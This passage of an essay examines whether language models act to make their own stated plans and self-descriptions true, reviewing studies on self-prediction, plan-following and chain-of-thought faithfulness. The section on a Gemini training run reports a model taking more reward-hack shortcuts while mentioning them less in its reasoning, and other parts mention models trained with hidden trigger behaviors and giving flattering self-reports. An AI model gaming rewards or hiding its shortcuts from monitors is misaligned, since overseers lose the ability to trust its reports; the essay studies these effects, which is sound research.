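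A fourth test gives the system a description of itself and checks whether it then acts in fitting ways that nobody has mentioned. For example, an agent that has written "I am careful" might back up a folder before running a command that could delete it. Daniel Wegner, Robin Vallacher and colleagues ran a similar experiment with people in 1986, which Velleman discusses. Participants did a clerical task, then filled in a questionnaire that suggested they had been either helping research or earning extra credit. Those who had thought of the task only in mechanical terms, such as making marks on paper, were more likely to accept the suggestion. They then tended to prefer future experiments described in the same terms.

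The selfish description worked as well as the generous one, which is hard to explain by a wish to look good. But the participants only stated preferences, and the new opportunities were worded like the questionnaire. A language model could easily pick up on the similar wording, so the act in the test should share no vocabulary with the self-description.

The last criterion is how the pull of a statement competes with other drives. The psychologist Joseph Nuttin imagined a son who is tempted to lie to his parents so that he can go on vacation with his friends. How much he will let the lie distort his picture of himself depends partly on how badly he wants to go. Similarly, an agent that has said it will run the tests first might discover that they take six hours, when the user needs a fix in one. If the agent ran them anyway, it would be treating its statement as an unbreakable rule, but if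 it dropped its plans at the slightest inconvenience, stating them would have little effect on what it does.

But a pure predictor would show competition too. In the library story, the announcement is 20 times as common when the character goes as when it stays home, so it multiplies the odds of a trip by 20. On a logarithmic scale, this adds a fixed amount, just as Velleman's robot adds *w* to a bid. So the predictor will often do what it has announced, but usually not if the act was very unlikely to begin with.

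For the predictor, the size of the push depends on how much an announcement reveals about what that kind of speaker will do, so a braggart's announcements have little effect. For Velleman's robot, it depends instead on how strongly the robot is disposed to act as its story says.

### What each explanation predicts

The table below gives plan-keeping its own column because a machine could stick to its plans without any interest in understanding itself. Bratman's reason for not reopening settled questions applies to machines too. *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (2020) points out that reconsidering one intention may mean revising a whole plan, which can take too long for a system that has to act quickly. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) applies Bratman's idea to current AI agents and treats their intentions as commitments that narrow their later choices.

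| Test | Continuation account | Instruction-following | Plan-keeping | Intelligibility motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the statement | The act tends to change | The act changes if the statement reads as an order | The act changes if the system adopts the new plan | The act changes if the system accepts the new description |
| Attribute it to someone else | Depends on how similar texts continue | Depends on that person's authority | The pull weakens unless the system takes over the plan | The pull weakens if the statement no longer describes the system |
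| Make statement and act clash | Repairs are as common as in similar texts, and so are false announcements | The system returns to the instruction | The system resumes or drops the plan, and avoids plans it expects to break | The system changes the act or explains it, and avoids false announcements |
| Give only a self-characterization | The system acts as such characters usually do | Little effect unless it reads as an order | Little effect, because there is no plan | The system does what would make sense for such an agent |
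| Add a competing reason | The statement shifts the odds but may lose | The instruction with higher priority wins | The plan holds unless reconsidering seems worthwhile | The statement wins when the other drives are nearly balanced |

All four explanations predict that changing a stated plan can change the act and that strong competing reasons can override the plan. Both predictions are still worth testing, because a system that failed these tests wouldn't have Velleman's mechanism, but passing them wouldn't show which explanation is right. Testing the effect of a self-characterization is more informative. If "I am careful" leads the system to make a backup that nobody asked for, plan-keeping can't explain the backup, and instruction-following can explain it only if the system treats the sentence as an implicit instruction.

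The continuation account is the hardest to separate from the intelligibility motive. People mostly act in ways that make sense, so the most likely next act in text about people is usually a sensible one. Having the model play a notorious promise-breaker wouldn't separate the two, because another broken promise would be both likely and easy to explain.

A better test would use an action that is likely but makes little sense. For example, the Manus agent began repeating similar actions while reviewing a batch of résumés. If the continuation account is right, the agent should become more likely to repeat an action the more often it has done so. If the agent instead wanted to understand itself, it should eventually stop or look for a reason to continue.

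Plan-keeping is easier to isolate because its effect should grow with the number of later steps that depend on the plan. Experimenters could compare an agent that has only written "I'll run the tests first" with one that has also planned four later steps that depend on the results. They should also vary who will read the plan. *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems* (2022) points out that announcing a plan creates social pressure to keep it, because other people count on us to follow through. If a model kept the plans in its messages to users but ignored those in its private reasoning, its behavior would look more like keeping a promise than trying to make sense of its own actions.

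### Does a system that predicts text want to be predictable?

One might argue that all these tests are unnecessary because training already gives a language model Velleman's motive. Training rewards the model for predicting text, and its own output is text, so perhaps it already wants its behavior to be predictable. Velleman seems to invite this argument when he says, following Lecky, that we want consistency as "the form of the predictable and the intelligible".

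Making accurate predictions, being predictable and making sense to oneself are three different things. In the first phase of training, people have already written the text that the model has to predict, so the model can't improve its score by making that text more regular. Suppose the text is a record of fair coin tosses. The best possible model gives heads and tails a 50% chance each, and its error on the usual measure is 1 bit per toss. When this model writes its own record of tosses, nobody could predict them better than chance.

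Now suppose the model gives heads 99% instead. A reader who knows those probabilities could predict the model's own writing with an average error of only about 0.08 bits per toss. But the model's error on the real coin tosses rises to about 3.3 bits, so training would push it back toward 50%, where its predictions are most accurate and its own writing is as unpredictable as the text it learned from.

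Reinforcement learning does train a model on text it wrote itself. But the reward usually depends on whether the attempt succeeded, so training would make the model more predictable only if being predictable helped it succeed or arose as a side effect.

Being able to predict an action is also different from understanding it. Someone who checks the front door five times every night can predict tomorrow's checks and still have no idea why they do it. Someone who orders soup on a whim may realize afterward that they were cold, and so understand a choice they couldn't have predicted. Velleman tends to treat prediction and understanding together, and in discussing dissonance he describes inexplicable and unexpected behavior as two sides of one problem. The two usually do go together in people, but a language model can have one without the other. For example, a model that gets stuck repeating one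 sentence is predictable, but its behavior makes no sense.

The shortcut also relies on a more general mistake, which is to assume that a trained system wants whatever its training rewarded. Natural selection favored ancestors who left many descendants, but that doesn't show that descendants are all anyone wants. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) describe a related mistake, the redescription fallacy, which is to argue that because training rewarded a model for predicting tokens, predicting tokens is all it can do.

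*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) comes close to this fallacy. The paper argues that if language models have implicit intentions at all, they intend only to predict the next token. Yet it also says that an implicit intention consists in a connection between an internal representation and behavior. Lindsey and colleagues found a "rabbit" feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku that helped determine how a line of verse ended, which looks more like an intention to write "rabbit" than an intention to predict. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that the feature represents a string of characters, not an animal. But that distinction matters less for a coding agent, whose plans are largely about text.

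Training on prediction might still have produced something like Velleman's motive indirectly. If people do want to make sense of themselves, the text they write will reflect it, and a model that captures how such people behave will predict that text better. The model might then use the same computation when it writes what the Assistant does next. Whether this would give the model the motive, or only let it portray someone who has it, depends on the larger, disputed question of whether language models want anything.

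### Who would have the motive?

Interpretationists hold that to have beliefs and desires is to behave in ways that those beliefs and desires would make rational. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) describes this view as requiring the right patterns in a system's behavior as a whole, but no particular inner states and no consciousness. So interpretationists would count an extensive enough match in behavior as a match in motive. If a model passed all five tests in many settings, they would have little reason to deny that it wanted to make sense of itself.

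*AI Wellbeing* (2025) makes a similar case for language agents, systems that add things like memory and planning to a language model. It also appeals to dispositionalism, the view that having a desire means being disposed to act, and perhaps to direct one's attention, in certain ways. One of its examples is a simulated character who plans a Valentine's Day party. The character's goal came from a description the researchers wrote for it, so a few sentences of text gave it something that dispositionalists may count as a desire.

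This supports only part of what Velleman's account requires. The character wants to hold a party because its description says so, and it might want to go fishing for the same reason. A standing wish to live up to descriptions of oneself would have to appear across many descriptions, including conflicting ones. The underlying language model will act out almost any description, so someone could argue that it supplies this wish, but a system that simply followed instructions would do the same.

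Another argument, which Millière and Buckner attribute to Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, starts from the fact that chatbots answer questions. Answering a question presupposes beliefs and intentions, so if a chatbot really answers, it has both. If Velleman were right that nobody can act for reasons without wanting to make sense of themselves, the chatbot would also have the intelligibility motive. But Velleman may have described only one way of being an agent, as Ward suggests, in which case a chatbot could have intentions without that motive.

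Language models may also lack the beliefs this mechanism needs. A system can't try to live up to a self-description unless it in some sense accepts it. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that language models meet key conditions for having internal representations. But Millière and Buckner say it is debatable whether a model has stable beliefs, because its answers change so much with the wording of a question. A model that agrees it is careful when asked one way and denies it when asked another doesn't have much of a self-description to live up to. It might still hold one steadily within a single task, which is all that Velleman's short stories require.

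Other philosophers deny that language models have intentions or agency of their own. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, call ChatGPT a "library-that-talks" that can take part in purposeful tasks without having purposes itself. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) compares conversation to keeping score of who is committed to what, and holds that people can judge a model's words against this score but the model keeps no score. The clash test bears on that claim, because a system that noticed and repaired its own broken announcements would be keeping at least part of the score.

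Keshet's *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) comes closest to bringing Velleman into this debate. It cites him and Bratman for the idea that a committed agent takes its actions as its own, but it doesn't discuss self-fulfilling narration. Keshet argues that commitment requires states that mean something to the system itself, and thinks a language model's output, like a thermometer's reading, means something only to the people who use it. On this view, the random draw that picks each token doesn't supply commitment, since the fact that an act could have come out differently doesn't make it the agent's own.

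Velleman could agree about randomness, since his robot chooses by what fits its story rather than by tossing a coin. A language model with the intelligibility motive would also need something besides random sampling to favor the more coherent plan. The network's probabilities might do this, since they depend on everything in the story so far.

The rest of Keshet's argument is that a language model's words mean nothing to it because it only manipulates symbols. The same may be true of Velleman's robot, which is also a computer running programs. If so, the argument is an objection to Velleman's claim that the robot is an agent, and it doesn't show that language models work differently from the robot.

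In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) set a standard for agency that doesn't require consciousness or life. An agent's goals and actions must depend on what that individual has learned and done, as when a cat develops a liking for pushing mugs off tables. They concluded that the language models of the time didn't meet this standard, but that an architecture like the one behind the Valentine's Day party might if combined with tools for acting in the world. In Velleman's account, an agent's next act also depends on its individual history, in the form of its story so far. An agent with a long record of its own work in its context has at least a history that its next act could depend on.

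The role-play view is harder to answer because it accepts much of the behavior that interpretationists point to. In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024), the computer scientist Murray Shanahan recommends describing a chatbot as playing someone who has beliefs. He calls a chatbot's professed desire for self-preservation "mere" role play. He also thinks that role play differs little from the real thing in some narrow contexts, and that giving agents longer lives and lasting memories could narrow the gap between playing a character with desires and having them. Carrying out a stated plan may be one of those narrow contexts. If an agent says it will run the tests first and then does, it has run them even if it was only playing a character, although we don't yet know whether the wish to make sense is also role play.

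*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) adds that models have no single character and can take on many roles, so it is doubtful that any of their apparent goals are their own. For Velleman, however, an agent needs unity only at a given time. He thought Sybil, who had many characters, showed how closely words and acts can be linked. A model can therefore meet this requirement while playing a pirate in one conversation and a lawyer in another, as long as it doesn't talk like the pirate while acting like the lawyer.

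Velleman's self-narrators, unlike improvising actors, express their own motives. Experimenters could look for this difference by asking a model to play an agent that doesn't care whether its behavior makes sense. If the model stopped explaining its departures from its plans, the wish to make sense would seem to belong to the Assistant character. If it kept explaining them in this and many other roles, that would be some reason to attribute the wish to whatever writes the roles, unless the model was bad at playing someone so unlike the Assistant.

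## How well do models' statements about themselves match what they do?

Suppose a researcher asks a language model whether it would drop a correct answer if a user objected, and it says it wouldn't. In a new conversation, the model answers a question correctly, the researcher objects, and the model keeps its answer. The model can't see the first conversation, so its earlier statement can't be the reason it kept the answer. It may have known how it behaves, or its training may have produced both the statement and the behavior.

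If everything happens in one conversation, the model's claim is still in its context when the user objects, and only then could the claim have helped to make itself true. Psychologists can't so cleanly separate claims that could affect behavior from claims that couldn't, because a student who has told a caller that they will vote may remember the call on election day. With a language model, we can first measure how accurate its self-descriptions are when they can't influence its behavior, and then see what changes when they can.

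### Asking in one conversation and testing in another

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) compared models' predictions about themselves with their measured behavior on nine tests, including tests of demographic bias, lying under pressure and breaking rules while working as an agent. They tested six small and mid-sized models and three frontier models, running each frontier model with and without written reasoning, for a total of twelve entries.

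In one test, the researchers asked models questions from a range of academic subjects. For each subject, they measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when the user pushed back, and they asked the model to predict that rate. They calculated the correlation *r* between the predicted and measured rates across subjects. An *r* of 1 would mean a perfect linear match between the two, and an *r* of 0 would mean no linear relationship. A model that predicted the same rate for every subject scored 0. The table gives averages over all the models and tests.

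| Source of the prediction | Average *r* |
|---|---|
| The model, about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, about AI agents in general, from the same description | 0.16 |
| The model, about itself, with a record of its own behavior in other conditions | 0.19 |
| A different model (Claude Sonnet 4) with the same record | 0.28 |
| The model, about itself, with the exact test questions | 0.24 |
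| The model, about AI agents in general, with the exact test questions | 0.28 |
| The other models' predictions about themselves, averaged, with the exact test questions | 0.35 |
| The other models' measured behavior, averaged | 0.53 |

Part of the reason for the 0.04 is that models often denied that they would give in. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, predicted that it would never do so on any subject. Seeing the exact questions improved the forecasts, but being asked about itself didn't clearly help a model. Its forecast for itself was about as good as its forecast for AI agents in general, since the gap between 0.24 and 0.28 is small enough to be due to chance.

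The 0.35 may be less damaging than it looks, because averaging several models' answers cancels out some of their individual errors. A fairer comparison uses a single model's answers. When models could see the exact questions, a model's answers correlated at 0.27 with its own behavior and at 0.25 with the behavior of other models.

Having nothing distinctive to report explains only some of the models' poor self-predictions. In a test of plain ability, only about 4% of the reliably measurable variation was specific to each model, because models mostly find the same subjects hard. In tests of how agents handle company policies, the share was about 97%, but models still didn't predict themselves well.

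Their errors also tended to flatter them. On the six tests that measured something harmful, models given only a description predicted rates for themselves that were 15 percentage points lower than for AI agents in general. When a high score was desirable, they predicted higher scores for themselves. The frontier models described themselves no more accurately than the smaller ones, although the comparison was too imprecise to rule out a modest improvement.

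Blandfort and Pawar suspect that models have learned a general picture of AI assistants from text about them, and draw on this picture when asked about their own behavior. Similarly, a student asked how likely they are to vote might give the usual campus turnout, rounded up. This answer would often be roughly right, because the student belongs to the group it describes. On this account, when a model's self-description matches its behavior in a separate conversation, the match mostly comes from a common cause, which leads the model both to behave like an AI assistant and to describe itself as one.

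A model may also fail to report its own unusual habits. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026), Kutsyk and Zieliński trained models to have hidden behaviors, such as replying entirely in French whenever a rare marker appeared in the prompt. The models didn't report these behaviors when asked about themselves. Kutsyk and Zieliński think such questions prompt stock claims about being helpful and harmless, which models pick up in post-training. They got accurate reports by training a small add-on to the network for each model. An earlier add-on, trained on other models, missed some of the behaviors entirely and in those cases nearly always led the model to report a behavior it didn't have.

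Another way to improve a model's self-descriptions is to train it on records of its own behavior, but this also changes the behavior. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of how often each had said yes to various kinds of question, then tested them on 40 kinds left out of the training. The correlation between Llama-3.3-70B's predictions about itself and its behavior rose from 0.46 to 0.93. Although the training consisted only of descriptions, it also changed how readily the models said yes. Afterward, Qwen2.5-72B's predictions matched its old behavior (0.95) better than its new behavior (0.85).

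Llama's behavior changed most, and its predictions fitted the new behavior (0.93) better than the old behavior it had learned to describe (0.74). This could mean that Llama came to act as it described itself, but one change to the network could also have shifted its words and its acts together. (Researchers have also trained invented self-descriptions into models, which is a better way to find out.)

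### Knowing one's next answer

Predicting a single answer is different from predicting a tendency, such as how consistently a model answers. An early study, *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity* (Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2023), gave OpenAI models number sequences with more than one correct continuation, such as 1, 2, 4, which could continue with 7 or 8. The models chose consistently across contexts 67% to 82% of the time, and more capable models were more consistent, although nobody had trained them for it. But they judged their own consistency poorly, sometimes overestimating and sometimes underestimating it. Despite their consistency, they also usually gave substantial probability to answers they didn't choose.

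*Do frontier LLMs know what they know* describes a game that tests whether a model can work out what it would have said. The model sees a multiple-choice question it has answered before, but not its answer. The experimenters tell it that its answer was wrong and ask it to choose a different one. A model that can anticipate its own answer will avoid it. Because a change in wording can alter an answer by itself, the experimenters compare the results with those from a version in which they say the earlier answer was lost in transmission.

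Several models changed their answers more often when told they had been wrong, and newer and larger models tended to do better. When the four models whose probabilities were available switched, they chose the option they had originally ranked second in 44% to 73% of cases. Two of the four, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok-3, also became less certain overall, so their switches may reflect more random choices rather than self-knowledge. The experimenters concluded that, with one exception, the models may have been compensating for an inability to predict their own answers.

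Models can learn to predict their own behavior better. Blandfort and Pawar trained models on 30,000 examples of predicting something about their own reply to a prompt, such as its second word. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy on new kinds of prediction rose from 46% to 74%. Always guessing the most common answer would have scored 43%. But the correlation between the model's descriptions of its general tendencies and its actual behavior hardly improved, rising from 0.18 to 0.19.

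They offer a tentative explanation. When a model is about to reply, the network's activity already contains some information about the reply, much as it contained "rabbit" before Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote its second line of verse. Training only has to connect that activity to a report. A tendency to give in to users across many subjects isn't present in the network's activity at any one moment, so training has nothing similar to connect. If this explanation is right, "I will run the tests first" could rest on better evidence than "I am careful", at least when running the tests is the very next step.

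### Do agents carry out the plans they write?

A plan in an agent's context can influence what the agent does. Oota and colleagues measured how often agents followed a plan when the researchers left it in view but didn't enforce it. A run passed if the agent carried out every step in order, even if it did other things in between. They report pass rates of 22–45% on three of their four sets of tasks, though one model passed only 12% of runs on software bugs. On the fourth set, which involved using websites, the three models passed 42–68% of runs.

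These rates can make agents look worse than they are, because one missed step fails the whole plan. An agent with a 78% chance of keeping to each step will complete about a third of its plans with four or five steps, a fifth of those with six or seven, and a tenth of those with eight to ten. The models' average results on another set of web tasks were almost exactly the same, at 32%, 21% and 10%. The decline was steeper on simulated household tasks, where the models completed 37–50% of plans with four or five steps, 5–21% of those with six or seven, and almost none of the longer ones. On those tasks, length seems to have caused more failures than a constant chance of missing each step would explain.

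Judging whether an agent followed a plan is also hard. Two people independently judged 100 of the household runs, and their agreement was 0.35 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The program that produced the pass rates agreed with each of them about as well as they agreed with each other.

To measure how much the plans mattered, we would need to know how often agents go through the same steps in the same order without writing a plan. Devstral-small, for instance, mostly went through the standard phases of fixing a bug even when nobody gave it a plan. Oota and colleagues ran agents without plans but compared only their success rates, which differed little from those of agents that wrote plans. With a plan, DeepSeek-V4's success rate rose from 44% to 48% on household tasks and fell from 38% to 36% on software bugs.

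The evidence that plans influence agents is clearer when people write the plans. Liu and colleagues found that a poor plan reduced an agent's success more than having no plan did, which would not have happened if agents ignored the plans in their context. But an agent might follow a user's plan because it follows instructions, and treat its own plan differently.

### Deleting the reasoning and replacing it

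Researchers can test more directly whether a model's answer depends on what it has written by changing the text and checking whether the answer changes. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports two such tests. Replacing a model's reasoning with an ellipsis changed no more than 20% of the answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. More answers changed when the reasoning was replaced with an argument for a wrong answer, including over half of every model's answers in a task about spotting anachronisms.

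The anachronism task was also the one where writing out the reasoning had improved accuracy least. The models could do the task without written reasoning, but they often followed bad reasoning. Velleman's robot could produce both results, since muting it may not change where it goes, even if a different announcement would have.

Deleting a statement may have little effect only because the statement agreed with what the model was going to do anyway, so a small effect doesn't show that the act is independent of what the model says. *Post-Hoc Reasoning* treats these as separate questions and uses the deletions to argue that most answers were settled before the reasoning began.

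Deleting text also disrupts the format a model is used to. *Why2Speak* (2026) controlled for this in experiments where models had to decide whether to intervene in a situation or hold back. It compared decisions made with the full reasoning, with the reasoning cut off halfway, and with neutral text of the same length replacing the missing part. After controlling for the disruption, it found that the content of the reasoning had a measurable but modest influence on the decisions.

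Wrong arguments also differ from plans in that an argument may change a model's answer by giving it reasons, good or bad, whereas "I will run the tests first" gives no reason for running them. But an answer without reasons can have some influence too. In *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026), researchers put a "Yes" or "No" in a model's own earlier turn, and this shifted its answer to a different question.

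### Using a self-description as an instruction

We can test a model's self-description by checking whether the description can produce the behavior it describes, instead of comparing it with past behavior. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) did this with Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*.

Researchers added an invented word to a model's vocabulary and adjusted only the numbers that represent it, leaving the rest of the network unchanged, until using the word in a request produced a particular behavior, such as a single-sentence reply. The training never explained the word, but the model could often describe its effect. When the word had been trained to produce wrong answers, the model said that such answers showed "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt".

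To test such descriptions, the researchers put them in the prompt in place of the invented word. They scored each result by how much of the gap it closed between the model's normal behavior and the training examples:

share of gap closed = (result − normal) / (examples − normal).

The model's normal answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the single-sentence examples averaged 1.2. The invented word and the description each closed 98% of this gap, bringing answers down to about two sentences. Across seven behaviors, the word closed 92% of the gap on average and the description closed 83%. The description closed only 32% of the gap for a word that made the model overuse "like".

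To produce these descriptions, a larger model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, condensed Gemma's answers to twelve questions into a single instruction. Single words that Gemma offered as synonyms were much less effective. The best one for each behavior closed 39% of the gap on average.

The same description can therefore either report behavior or cause it. The invented word was already making answers short before anyone asked the model for a description, so the description only reported what was happening, like the remark of a robot already rolling toward the closet. When the same description was part of a prompt, it made new answers short. But it was then an instruction from a user, so a tendency to follow instructions is enough to explain the effect. The result doesn't show that the model would make its behavior match a description it had merely given of itself.

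A sentence can also produce a behavior without describing it in a way people would recognize. One of Gemma's synonyms for the single-sentence word was "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and Gemini-2.5-Flash's median answer from 37 sentences to 4. A self-description might likewise change what a model does while giving readers little information, so we can't judge whether it is true by whether it changes the model's behavior.

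### Changing the words without changing the act

If a model's talk about an act helps to cause the act, then less talk should lead to less of it. A small training run at Google bears on this. In that run, a penalty for reward hacks, which are ways of getting a good score without doing the task properly, was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduces Google's safety work on the new model, which includes this run. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from the accompanying safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Google, 2026).

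During training, the model's use of words associated with such shortcuts fell by 61%, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. Someone who read only its reasoning might have concluded that it was becoming more honest. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a similar run where the reasoning did not count toward the penalty, the model went on mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty made the model mention them less.

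The change was less complete than the 61% suggests. If the signs in the solutions are a fair count of shortcuts, the model took 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. On that count, it mentioned about 80, down from about 89, and left about 46 unmentioned, up from about 11. So it still admitted to most of its shortcuts, though apparently in fewer or less obvious words.

The run shows that training can change what a model says about its actions much more than it changes the actions themselves. Mentioning a shortcut may still affect whether the model takes it. Training rewarded good scores, which would have encouraged shortcuts in any case, and the model's use of them might have increased even faster if it had kept discussing them.

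This matters for Velleman's account because he infers from patients like Sybil that whatever controls speech and whatever controls movement must respond to each other. In Google's run, the model's statements partly stopped matching its actions. Similarly, a person who is scolded for admitting to shortcuts may learn to stop admitting them. An agent with a strong enough wish to keep its story true would have taken fewer shortcuts or kept admitting to them. The penalty and the reward together outweighed any such wish the model had.

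### How strong is the pull of a statement?

Velleman's account requires a statement to have only a modest influence on what the agent does, enough to settle close choices but not to override strong reasons. An agent that abandons its plan halfway may have found a strong reason to do so, such as a page that doesn't contain what it expected. Oota and colleagues didn't control how strong such reasons were, so a low pass rate might mean that plans have little influence or that the agents often found good reasons to change course.

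*When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) compared the effects of inserting a statement that committed an agent to a strategy and inserting filler of the same length. The agent's behavior varied less from run to run with the commitment than with the filler, but its accuracy did not clearly improve. The difference from an agent given neither was too uncertain to support a conclusion. The statement also differed from the filler in tone and vocabulary, so the commitment itself may not have caused the effect.

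The effect occurred mainly on questions where the agent had previously been inconsistent. We would expect this from Velleman's robot, whose announcements affect its choice only when its bids are close. But a pure predictor of text would show the same pattern, since an announcement seldom leads it to an act that was very unlikely to begin with. Also, an agent that already does the same thing every time can't become more consistent.

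Blandfort and Pawar's test of giving in to users could be adapted to check whether a model's prediction changes its behavior. They asked for predictions in separate conversations, and their analysis assumes that asking doesn't affect behavior. Experimenters could instead leave the prediction in the conversation and then push back on the model's correct answers. The original test already measured how often each model gives in on each subject without a prediction, which indicates how strong a tendency a prediction of standing firm would have to overcome. In some runs, experimenters could also insert the opposite prediction, "I would probably give in", to see whether the model then gives in more often.

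Models' flattering predictions about themselves might resemble those of the participants in Sherman's study, who overestimated how likely they were to collect for charity but agreed to do it far more often than people who hadn't made a prediction. A model that says it would never give in is wrong about how it behaves without that claim in its context, but having the claim there might make it give in less often.

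## Does it matter to the model that the earlier statement was its own?

A model might stick to a claim in its context, but perhaps only if the claim counts as its own. A system with the intelligibility motive should be influenced more by its own words than by the same words from someone else, while a crude text predictor, which just continues the text, should treat both alike.

A model might stick to its own earlier statements more than to someone else's simply because it predicts text well. In the conversations that models learn from, people presumably stand by their own answers more often than by a stranger's, and a model could learn that pattern without any drive to understand itself. Such an effect would therefore rule out only the crudest version of the continuation account, in which the model treats an earlier statement the same way whoever made it.

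"Own" can mean three things here. The network may have produced the statement, the statement may appear in the part of the conversation that the chat software marks as the model's turn, or a user may tell the model that it wrote the statement. For people these nearly always go together, but experimenters can separate them in a model.

### Showing a model its first answer

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models which of two latitudes was correct for a given city. They then repeated the question and asked for a final answer. In half the runs the model could see its first answer, and in the other half they replaced it with "xx", which erased it completely in a way that isn't possible with a person.

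Before its final answer, the model also got advice in a message that gave another model's answer and stated accuracy, from 50% to 100%. The researchers made up both the other model and its answers. In some runs, they also replaced the advice with "xx". Google's Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small open model, answered 2,000 questions in each version of the experiment. The table shows how often its final answer differed from its first. I calculated the 12% from the other averages.

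| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 12% | 0% |
| Agreed with the first answer | almost 0% | 0% |
| Disagreed with the first answer | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| All versions together | 32.5% | 13.1% |

The runs without advice give the cleanest comparison. Seeing its first answer gave Gemma no new information about the city, since the same network had produced that answer from the same question. Yet it never changed an answer it could see. Its confidence was also about 21 percentage points higher when it could see the answer. The researchers calculated confidence from the probabilities Gemma gave the two options.

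When its first answer was hidden, Gemma changed that answer much too easily if the adviser disagreed. Someone who weighs the evidence correctly should switch only if the adviser is more likely to be right than they are. But when the adviser was right 60% of the time, Gemma had to be 92% confident in its first answer to have an even chance of keeping it. Even when the adviser was right only 50% of the time, Gemma had to be 77% confident. Showing Gemma its first answer partly corrected this, bringing its final confidence after disagreement closer to what the evidence supported.

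To check whether Gemma was just copying the visible answer, the researchers asked it which of two numbers was even and, in some runs, planted the wrong answer in its turn. Gemma changed the planted answers 74.5% of the time but its own correct answers only 8.8% of the time, so it must have reread the question. The researchers also tested whether anything written in the context might outweigh what a model has to recall from training, by inventing cities and listing all their latitudes in the context. Gemma still changed its answer about half as often when that answer was visible as when it was hidden (17.2% against 33.2%).

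Three other models showed the same bias. OpenAI's o1-preview changed 18.1% of the answers it could see and 42.6% of those it couldn't. Without advice, GPT-4o changed only 0.7% of its visible answers, compared with 35.2% of its hidden ones. A single piece of opposing advice nearly eliminated this difference, with GPT-4o switching 83.8% of the time when its answer was visible and 87.9% when it was hidden.

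A common cause can't explain these results, because the network and the question were the same whether or not the answer was visible. No one had told the models to be consistent, either. But the results involve answers rather than plans. Gemma can't put a city at 25 degrees north by saying that it is there, so sticking to "b" could only make it true that "b" was its answer.

Being consistent also differs from being intelligible. If an adviser who is right 90% of the time disagrees with me, changing my mind makes sense and is easy to explain. Velleman's motive therefore gives me little reason to resist the advice, whereas a bare wish to be consistent gives me a reason to resist it. Gemma switched more often when the adviser was more accurate, even with its own answer in view, so it wasn't simply sticking to that answer. In the version later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Kumaran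 and colleagues call the bias "self-consistency preservation", which seems a safer description than a wish to make sense.

### When another model gave the answer

Kumaran and colleagues then told Gemma that the first answer came from a different model of similar size, and the bias disappeared. Gemma's final answer differed from the first one 31.3% of the time when the first answer was hidden and 33.2% of the time when it was visible, which is not a significant difference.

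This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ownership, because the new message changed more than the answer's author. It also described the other model's accuracy as unknown, while the original message didn't mention the reliability of Gemma's own answer. Gemma may have ignored the other model's answer because nothing in the message indicated that it was reliable.

Still, a careful reasoner would have done the reverse, because a second model's opinion is new evidence, even if weak, while repeating one's own opinion adds none. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that a visible answer serves as a stand-in for the evidence behind it. Ortega and colleagues described a similar mistake, in which a model takes its own random choice between two boxes as evidence of where the prize is. When a person in a conversation says "b", they probably have some reason for saying it. A model that has learned this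 may treat its own answers the same way.

So the crude continuation account has trouble here, unless the remark about accuracy explains everything. Three other accounts avoid this problem: the model might be biased toward consistency with itself, it might treat its answer as evidence of knowledge it no longer has access to, or it might write what people usually say when asked whether they want to change their answer.

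### An argument from an earlier session

In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) changed less of the wording. They had each model write an argument for a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. In a new session, the model answered the question normally. If it answered correctly, they showed it the argument and asked again. Half the time the argument was anonymous, and half the time a note said that the model itself had produced it in an earlier session when asked the same question.

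The note made all seven models more likely to abandon their correct answers, by 7.1 percentage points on average. Percentage points are a poor way to compare the models, though, because one that already gives in 97% of the time has little room to give in more. The last column therefore shows how much the note multiplied the odds of giving in, which I calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Gave in to an anonymous argument | Gave in to "its own" argument | Odds multiplied by |
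|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.3% | 97.8% | 1.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.8% | 80.4% | 1.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 64.3% | 83.0% | 2.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 39.3% | 54.3% | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 23.4% | 30.4% | 1.4 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 23.0% | 24.0% | 1.1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 17.5% | 20.3% | 1.2 |

GPT-5.1 and Gemma-4-26B gave in to anonymous arguments about equally often, but the note affected GPT-5.1 much more. So the note's effect varies between models, and not only because some were already closer to giving in. Within the Qwen family, the effect shrinks as the models get larger.

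The models apparently responded to the note about who wrote the argument rather than to anything they recognized in the argument itself. In another part of the study, which used no note, a model's own arguments persuaded it about as often as other models' arguments did (50.2% against 48.6% on average).

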